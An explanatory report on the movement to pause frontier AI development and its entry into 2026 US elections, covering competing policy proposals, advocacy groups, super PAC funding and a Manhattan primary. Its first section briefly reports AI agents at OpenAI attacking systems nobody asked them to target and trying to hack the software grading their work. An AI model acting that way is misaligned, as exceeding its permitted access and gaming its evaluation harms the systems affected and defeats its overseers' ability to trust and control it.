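# The campaign to pause advanced AI development enters electoral politics

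## What a pause on AI development would stop, and the election terms used here

A pause on AI development is a halt to training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability until stated conditions are met. Campaigners want governments to impose one on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. They have called for this since 2023, and the demand entered US election campaigns in 2026.

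Supporters of a pause fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next and progress may become too fast for people to check. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies also warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited a recent incident at his competitor OpenAI, where a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. The damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that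 within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Campaigners do not expect any AI company to stop on its own, though a worried one could. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that no company or country will pause alone, because the first company to build a new AI earns a great deal of money and the first country gains a great deal of power. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the same pressure from inside the industry. Campaigners therefore address governments, which can bind every company at once.

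News reports often confuse this demand with a ban on superintelligence, a moratorium on data centers, and "pacing". The confusion is understandable, since Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has sponsored a pause, a ban and a moratorium, the first two in a single bill. The demands differ in what activity must stop, who enforces the stop, and what ends it.

### Pause

A pause would mainly stop training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. PauseAI (2024) proposed to halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. Frontier developers passed that level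 long ago, so in 2026 the rule would cover every frontier training run. It would not apply to narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

PauseAI wants an international agency to enforce this, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and set up under a treaty that every UN member signs. The agency would look for forbidden training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centers and encouraging whistleblowers. New training runs above a much lower size would also need its approval, and PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters, which is small enough for a phone. The halt would end when developers could guarantee safety and the technology was under democratic control, though PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. It wants the United States, or even California alone, to start immediately, before the treaty is in place, because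 nearly all the leading companies are there. But it doesn't think one country can maintain a pause for long if others continue development.

A different pause is now before Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, would halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has written clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans to the agency before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public.

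PauseAI's halt would end only after a scientific achievement, while the bill's would end once the rules were in place, even if nobody had learned much about controlling the systems in the meantime. A strict regulator might write rules that few models could meet, but the bill leaves that to the regulator. One supporter of "a pause" may therefore mean a delay of a year or two, and another a delay without limit.

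The slogan is deliberately short. PauseAI sees the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and would back a better one if it appeared. But a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

### Superintelligence ban

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. A ban on it would still let companies improve their models up to that level. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Sanders quotes in his draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), called for a prohibition that would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely. Sanders and Casar want their ban to be permanent. Their new agency would enforce it and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence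 it found. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the published descriptions differ. In the summary that Sanders and Casar released in early September, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. When they unveiled the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported a definition with only the word "exceeds". If the text includes "match", the ban could apply to a product already on the market. AI that matches human performance is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders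 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI.

The bill would also prohibit what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a list Casar has highlighted. According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Amodei wrote in September that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception but that "the picture is totally different" today. On a broad reading of the deception item, the bill would therefore ban some current models as well as future technology.

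### Data center moratorium

A data center is a building full of computers. A moratorium on data centers stops the construction of new ones but not the use of existing ones. Local governments can impose a moratorium through their land-use powers, often for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI, such as electricity prices, water or noise.

The national version is the bill Sanders drafted in March 2026. It would freeze "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centers. This category includes any site where companies develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need, whatever its owner uses it for. The Secretary of Energy would check compliance and could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits conditional on compliance.

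The freeze on construction would end only when Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. One condition is federal review of AI products before release. Others concern job losses, the sharing of AI wealth, electricity bills, the climate, union jobs and the right of local communities to refuse a site. Together the conditions amount to a broad program of regulation, of which AI safety is one part. Sanders would also ban the export of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, to keep companies from building abroad instead.

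### Pacing

Pacing means slowing frontier development through tests, approvals or waiting periods, without a general halt. Amodei, its most prominent advocate, says it "does not mean halting model training". He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Amodei nevertheless wants substantial regulation from Congress. Under the proposals described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He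 also wants the law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The most distinctive part is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

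Pacing has no end date, because it is meant as a permanent way of running the industry, but each delay ends when the waiting period is over or the model passes its tests. Pacing would still amount to a pause if a government used its power to block every new frontier model, though Amodei clearly intends that power for exceptional cases.

### One training run under each demand

Suppose a company owns a working data center, with all its chips installed, and wants to use it to train a model well beyond its last one. The training run will take 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

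Under PauseAI's proposal, the run could not start because it is a hundred times over the limit, and inspectors could detect it from the electricity it draws. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would delay the run at least until Congress funds the new agency, the agency writes its rules, and the company then files its plans. The company may eventually train the same model.

It is less clear whether a superintelligence ban alone would stop the company. The company may go ahead if it expects the model to fall short of superintelligence, but developers cannot predict a model's abilities exactly before training and may learn only from testing that it is superintelligent. In that case they have committed a crime, and the agency supervises the model's destruction. A cautious company might hold back for that reason. If the ban includes the list of precursor characteristics, developers could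 break the law long before they built a superintelligent model.

Under a data center moratorium, the company can start tonight because the building and chips are already in place. It would run into trouble only if it wanted to add equipment. Sanders's draft counts server racks as part of a data center and does not define "upgrading", so lawyers could argue for some time about whether new chips qualify. The moratorium would restrict the company later, when it needed a bigger site for its next model.

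With pacing, the company writes its risk assessment and begins work on the model. Evaluators inside the company monitor the work, and the model goes through mandatory tests before release. The government could step in, but if nothing alarming turns up, the company gets its stronger model somewhat later than it wanted. It then waits two or three months before using that model to develop a successor.

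### US election terms

Americans usually choose members of Congress in two rounds. In the **primary**, which states hold on different dates between about March and September, voters pick each party's candidate. A few states, including California, instead put all the candidates on one ballot and advance the top two, regardless of party. In the **general election**, in November, voters choose among the remaining candidates. Many districts lean so heavily toward one party that the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Turnout in primaries is also low, so a small, committed group of voters or a well-funded advertising campaign can have more effect than it would in November.

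The **midterms** are the general elections held halfway through a president's four-year term. On 3 November 2026 voters chose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and many state and local officials. The presidency was not at stake, and a federal law imposing a pause would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both chambers to override a veto.

A **super PAC** is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from individuals, unions and corporations, so long as the money does not go directly to a candidate's campaign (Urwin, 2026, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). It mostly buys advertising, and it may not coordinate its spending with the candidate. The law sets low limits on donations to candidates, so an industry or wealthy donor that wants to spend millions on a race will generally use a super PAC.

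A **candidate pledge** is a candidate's public promise to support or oppose a policy if elected. Courts won't enforce it, but a campaign group can publish the list of signers and tell voters when one of them breaks the promise.

A **ballot measure** puts a question directly to voters, who may pass or reject a law. States and localities in the United States hold them, but there are no national ones. A town's voters might therefore use one to block a data center, but a nationwide pause has to come through the federal government.

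### The main organizations

PauseAI is an international volunteer movement, active in more than 15 countries, that organizes protests and outreach to lawmakers in support of a global pause. It is separate from PauseAI US, which has its own leadership. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause. ControlAI is a policy organization that briefs lawmakers on the dangers of advanced AI and develops proposals for governing it.

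Two other groups spend money on elections. Public First is a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. They set it up alongside two super PACs to support candidates who favor stronger AI regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the industry and attacks those who want stricter rules. Its supporters include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman of OpenAI.

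Public First campaigns for AI regulation in general and is not the electoral arm of the pause movement. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes a pause. A candidate who benefits from Public First's spending may want nothing stronger than safety tests and transparency.

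## Open letters, protests and lobbying, 2023 to 2025

The demand for a pause first drew wide attention in March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover every major developer. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that would make any system built under them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

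The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months would not be enough for all the regulation it wanted, but hoped the proposal would build political will. The institute had set no numerical limit on training. It suggested basing one on the amount of computation in a training run, and PauseAI later proposed a figure.

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, according to Digital Trends, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang signed it. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by the end of March, and over 30,000 people within a year. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before the institute was ready and pranksters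 added the names of people who had not signed.

No company announced a pause. When a podcast host asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why he couldn't email his engineers to tell them to stop, he replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on. He said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). The campaigners soon came to much the same view about governments, though Pichai wanted regulation, not a moratorium.

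Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In April, The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported that he also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start "for some time". OpenAI may therefore have been doing roughly what the institute wanted for a while, but Altman made no commitment and the company kept building on GPT-4. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but required nothing of its signatories. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that many industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

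Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to let people voice their anxiety about AI without fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". The letter did well by that standard, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with helping to normalize such fears. Governments also became much more active over the following year. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, though neither the letter nor these measures stopped a training run. It is hard to say how much of the government activity the letter caused, because ChatGPT had got politicians' attention by itself.

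Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that those behind it were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Anthony Aguirre, who had organized the letter as the institute's executive director, wrote a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that "safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside", by lawmakers.

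### PauseAI's protests and treaty plan

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, putting his job as a chief executive on hold. A handful of people held its first protest that month, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI protested at the Bletchley summit in November, and in May 2024 its members demonstrated in 13 countries before the next summit, in Seoul.

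Miller (2026) recalls in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the British chapter had never drawn 50 people to a protest when he began organizing it more or less full time in 2025. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, in what he calls the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on AI's risks. He estimates that attendance has doubled about every seven months. But half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and a commenter on Miller's post pointed out that this leaves around 150 for PauseAI. The commenter's figures for four protests over about two and a half years were 20, 20, 40 and 150, so attendance grew but did not double steadily.

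PauseAI often protests at summits because it expects a treaty to begin at one, with a few countries opening negotiations and others joining later. It cites as precedents the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These are encouraging but were relatively easy cases, since no army depended on blinding lasers and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs. Frontier AI is much more valuable than either to the countries that would have to give it up.

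As a fallback that needs no treaty, PauseAI also wants to lobby the companies in the AI chip supply chain and the governments that have power over them. By its account, Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use for training, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the rest of the industry would stop too.

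A pause would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. PauseAI expects that someone may eventually be able to train a superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. To prevent this, it suggests that governments consider restrictions on publishing better training methods and even on improving computer hardware. Such rules would affect far more people than the few companies that a pause would stop today.

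*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power. Its co-author Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI. Stop AI, formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, demanded a ban on artificial general intelligence and used more confrontational methods. Police arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI avoids such methods, and Miller describes his chapter's tone as more measured than that of a typical advocacy group.

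### Lobbying politicians already in office

Protests were the most visible part of PauseAI's work, but its founder, Meindertsma, has said that he spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists. He has also said that this volunteer lobbying produced most of the results.

The campaign focused on sitting politicians because it wanted a treaty, which only governments can negotiate. PauseAI also thought that politicians' main problem was "a lack of information" and that they had not absorbed the danger emotionally. If that is right, the remedy is to brief politicians rather than replace them, since their replacements would need the same briefing. ControlAI built its whole strategy on this idea. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, staff following its Direct Institutional Plan try to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including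 civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position.

PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024) proposed sending some 600 officeholders, including every member of Congress and every governor, a parcel containing two books, a personal letter and a T-shirt. The organizers wanted the parcels to arrive before election season, by mid-July, because the political season was "bound to be a bruiser" and after Labor Day their message would "get lost in the chaff". They presented the project as education, left out draft legislation and took care to avoid lobbying. They acknowledged that PauseAI volunteers had met dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad, with "mixed" results and no new laws. PauseAI US has since become more willing to lobby, and its *Donate to help pause AI* lists lobbying as one of the group's two main activities.

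US law may have encouraged the caution. Charities that receive tax-deductible donations can't support or oppose candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Campaigners also had a tactical reason to stay out of party politics, since a group that wants help from every party makes enemies by campaigning against one. Miller calls PauseAI UK "strictly non-partisan". But none of the groups seems to have published a full argument against electoral work, and they may have done little of it partly because no prominent candidate was proposing a pause.

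### The elections of 2024 and 2025

A pause barely featured in the 2024 elections in the United States, Britain and the European Union, or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Australia. There is little sign that any party or prominent candidate campaigned for one, or that campaigners used scorecards or questionnaires to press candidates on it. As a result, there are no useful vote shares from before 2026 to show how a pro-pause candidate might do.

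Britain came closest to making frontier AI an election promise. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party pledged binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, and it won a large majority. More than a year later, ministers were telling Parliament that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Regulation is a much weaker demand than a pause, but Labour still felt able to put it off, presumably because few people had voted for the party because of that pledge.

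### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and a different demand. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Sanders later quoted this call in his data center bill.

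Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement has no time limit. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That threshold is far higher than GPT-4 and higher than the definitions reported for the Sanders and Casar bill, so people who use and like current AI can sign without much discomfort.

This may help to explain the range of signatories. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. The Future of Life Institute also counted seven former members of Congress from both parties and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of its newsletter, and the institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015 signatures.

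The signatories disagreed about what the Statement called for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both readings are possible because the Statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how to measure public buy-in. A legislator turning it into law would have to settle both questions.

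### Campaigns outside the United States

British campaigners got signatures from many more politicians than PauseAI US did, though mostly by asking for less than a pause. In August 2025, PauseAI's UK chapter published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 lawmakers had signed, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. Members had emailed their own MPs to ask for support.

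At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report on their models' abilities and risks, and on whether outsiders had taken part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the details of its safety tests. The signatories said this "sets a dangerous precedent", according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Google DeepMind denied breaking its commitments. It had published a six-page summary three weeks after the release and said a fuller report would follow, according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

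Miller notes that Google did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but gave it pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The pressure may have helped, though Google could have had other reasons. Several MPs who had signed the letter spoke in a December 2025 parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK helped to organize. PauseAI UK also screened a documentary in Parliament, but a commenter on Miller's post recalled him saying that only one or two MPs came.

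ControlAI has a larger operation. By its own count, since November 2024 it has briefed the prime minister's office, more than 150 UK parliamentarians, and more than 300 lawmakers in total across the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany. By early May 2026, 125 British politicians supported its campaign, 32 of them in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the Lords and the Commons, where they made up about one MP in fourteen. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading the effort.

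ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Politicians who sign it are not endorsing a pause or asking any company to stop a training run, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many would vote for a pause. ControlAI has also given Downing Street a draft bill.

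The campaign offers some evidence that meetings persuade legislators more effectively than emails do. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that ControlAI's British subscribers gained five to ten supporters by sending more than 10,000 emails, while its staff won most of their 125 supporters through about 160 meetings. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of meetings, since politicians who agree to one are probably more sympathetic to begin with. MPs have also tabled an amendment that would recognize superintelligence as a national security threat, the first proposed UK legislation to do so, but the Commons had not considered it when that assessment appeared.

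Eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference that PauseAI held there in February 2026. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the drafting of the EU's AI Act, argued that the act's code of practice could cover AI that companies use internally. In Germany, 152 professors signed a statement organized by PauseAI's local chapter urging the government to support "red lines" for AI. PauseAI spent under $600,000 in its first three years, and by mid-2026 it had only enough money to last until October.

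The movement also had no organized presence in Asia, a serious gap because it wants a treaty that includes China. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for reining in the race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

During the municipal campaign of early 2026, PauseAI's French chapter asked candidates to sign pledges on AI safety, although French mayors have no power over the training of frontier models. The effort drew national press coverage.

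## The first election contests over AI, January to July 2026

American candidates were arguing about AI by early 2026, but no prominent candidate was yet proposing to pause its development. Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Luke Bronin, running for the House in Connecticut, wanted to use taxes to spread the wealth AI creates. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* counted both among a growing number of Democrats who had made AI regulation central to their campaigns.

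The biggest fights concerned whether states should regulate AI companies and whether to let those companies keep building data centers.

### Data centers and the Sanders moratorium

Data centers had already been a campaign issue in 2025, when Mikie Sherrill and Abigail Spanberger criticized them while running for governor of New Jersey and Virginia. Both won. Axios called this "a winning message", though it was a good year for Democrats generally and the two might have won without it.

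By February some Republicans had taken up the issue too. Tom Leonard, running for governor of Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium on data center construction, and Republicans from Oklahoma to Maryland also wanted pauses. They complained mainly about jobs, energy costs and public subsidies, which Leonard called "corporate welfare". According to Axios' *AI's populist moment*, no AI super PAC, including those campaigning for AI safety, had aligned itself with such candidates in either party.

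Sanders tried to connect the anger over data centers to the fear of losing control of AI. On 25 March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the data center moratorium bill. By his office's count, more than 100 local communities had enacted moratoriums and 12 states were considering them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". That sounds much like PauseAI's demand, but the bill would stop construction, not training.

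Sanders's bill addresses AI safety through one of its conditions for ending the freeze, a law requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Reviewers would have to make sure that a product did not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".

The condition would give AI companies a reason to want a safety law, since they need new data centers and could get them no other way. But they would have this reason only after the bill passed, and they would fight hardest before then. The approval requirement applies only before a product is released, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

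Sanders's office cited AI executives in support of the bill. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries would stop too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Neither endorsed a freeze on data center construction. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June.

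### Who paid for the two super PAC networks

Most of the money in these elections came from people who build AI or invest in it. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to work in both parties and to oppose "policies that stifle innovation". It wanted one national set of rules for AI instead of separate state laws.

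The group's main funders are Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Others include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analytics company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The best-documented donors are Brockman and OpenAI's investors, though journalists often describe the group's spending as OpenAI's. The group reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, put the figure at a little over $75 million in July. The group's own total probably includes pledges. The group spends much of the money through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission.

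Leading the Future had a model in Fairshake, a super PAC that spent about $200 million for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist who runs Leading the Future with the Republican Zac Moffatt, is also Fairshake's spokesman. Politicians in both parties noticed that one of Fairshake's targets, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat, and that Congress later passed a stablecoin law the industry wanted.

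Public First's founders wanted to provide the opposition that had been missing from the crypto fight. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. By the end of June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of the total in February. Public First Action does not publish its donors' names, so the source of most of the rest is not publicly known.

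Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that the nonprofit could use neither gift to influence any candidate's election. Yet Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, when that PAC was spending heavily on one Manhattan primary. If the nonprofit kept to the restriction, that money came from other donors. Anthropic's gifts would still have helped, because they paid for public education that the nonprofit might otherwise have funded with money it could spend on elections.

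Amodei donated $1 million directly to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

The two networks attacked each other fiercely, but they disagreed about less than their advertising implied. Both accepted some regulation, and neither wanted a pause. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), their main dispute was whether federal rules should override state laws, though Brad Carson of Public First would accept an override as part of a comprehensive federal law.

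### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, in November 2025. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was running to succeed Jerry Nadler, the retiring representative for New York's 12th Congressional District. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic.

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019. In the Assembly he wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and sponsored it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, which it defined as more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It would also have prohibited them from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk,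 according to Tech Brew (2025). However, the bill put no general limit on training.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after persuading legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then said it supported the final law, but kept spending against the man who had written it.

CNBC's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) reported that Vlasto and Moffatt had called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. Bores used the attack in a fundraising appeal the same day. According to Bores, the group pledged three weeks later to spend at least $10 million against him. His article in The Nation, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), said the group's founders had publicly stated that they wanted to "make an example" of him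 so that no politician would try to regulate AI again.

Others who worked on AI policy saw the threat the same way. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Adam Billen of Encode AI, which advocates for regulation, told Politico that the aim was "to scare other legislators into submission". Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator and one of about 20 state lawmakers across the country who stay in touch about technology bills, told the magazine, "We're all pretty nervous."

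### What Bores proposed

Bores published a plan for AI legislation in Congress in February. Axios' *First look* reported that he wanted independent safety tests for powerful models, mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents, and agreements with allies on standards that would prevent an arms race. He also proposed age checks for AI tools, a national privacy law, and an "AI dividend" that would pay Americans a share of the gains from taxes on large AI companies. The plan, which eventually ran to 43 points, did not include a pause.

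Bores's data center policy was close to the opposite of Sanders's. Under Bores's plan, companies that ran their sites mostly on renewable energy and paid for grid improvements would go to the front of the line for permits. Our Revolution, a group linked to Sanders, endorsed Bores anyway. Bores thought his work on AI regulation was a big part of the reason.

Bores shared some of the pause movement's fears. In *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), a May interview with the New York Editorial Board, a panel of local journalists, he said that the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 10 percent and that he found this estimate reasonable. But he wanted the government to act faster on rules for AI rather than halt it. He said that about 10 percent of Americans wanted to stop AI and "put the genie back in the bottle", another 10 percent wanted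 to "let it rip", and he belonged with the remaining 80 percent.

### The campaign in Manhattan

Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores, in December, was about the RAISE Act. It attacked state regulation and showed the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, a former funder of the effective altruism movement, from which many AI safety groups grew. Vlasto told Politico that Bores was part of a "'doomer' ecosystem". Bores raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups in the last three months of 2025, but he also raised $364,000 from employees of major AI labs.

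Six weeks later the group changed the subject and accused Bores, in its second advertisement, of making "hundreds of thousands of dollars" by building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) while he was at Palantir. ICE raids were then leading the news, and few accusations could do more damage in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores replied that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left the company over it, and he sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. The advertisement did not mention that Lonsdale, one of the group's founding backers, had co-founded Palantir.

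Public First's affiliate answered with an advertisement about "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up another super PAC to support Bores. This support gave Bores's opponents a new line of attack. At a debate on 4 June, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and Nadler's chosen successor, said Bores was telling voters about the AI company spending against him but not about Anthropic or the "crypto billionaire" spending for him. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores.

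By the end, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, a little under its pledge. AI and crypto groups supporting him had spent $18 million to $19 million, depending on the count, including roughly $13 million from Public First's network and $3.3 million from Larsen's super PAC. AI money favored Bores by more than two to one. But a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million on Lasher, which brought outside spending on the two sides almost level.

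### The result and the disagreement over its meaning

Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, got 11 percent, the health researcher Nina Schwalbe got 7 percent, and George Conway, a lawyer known for his attacks on President Trump, got 6 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

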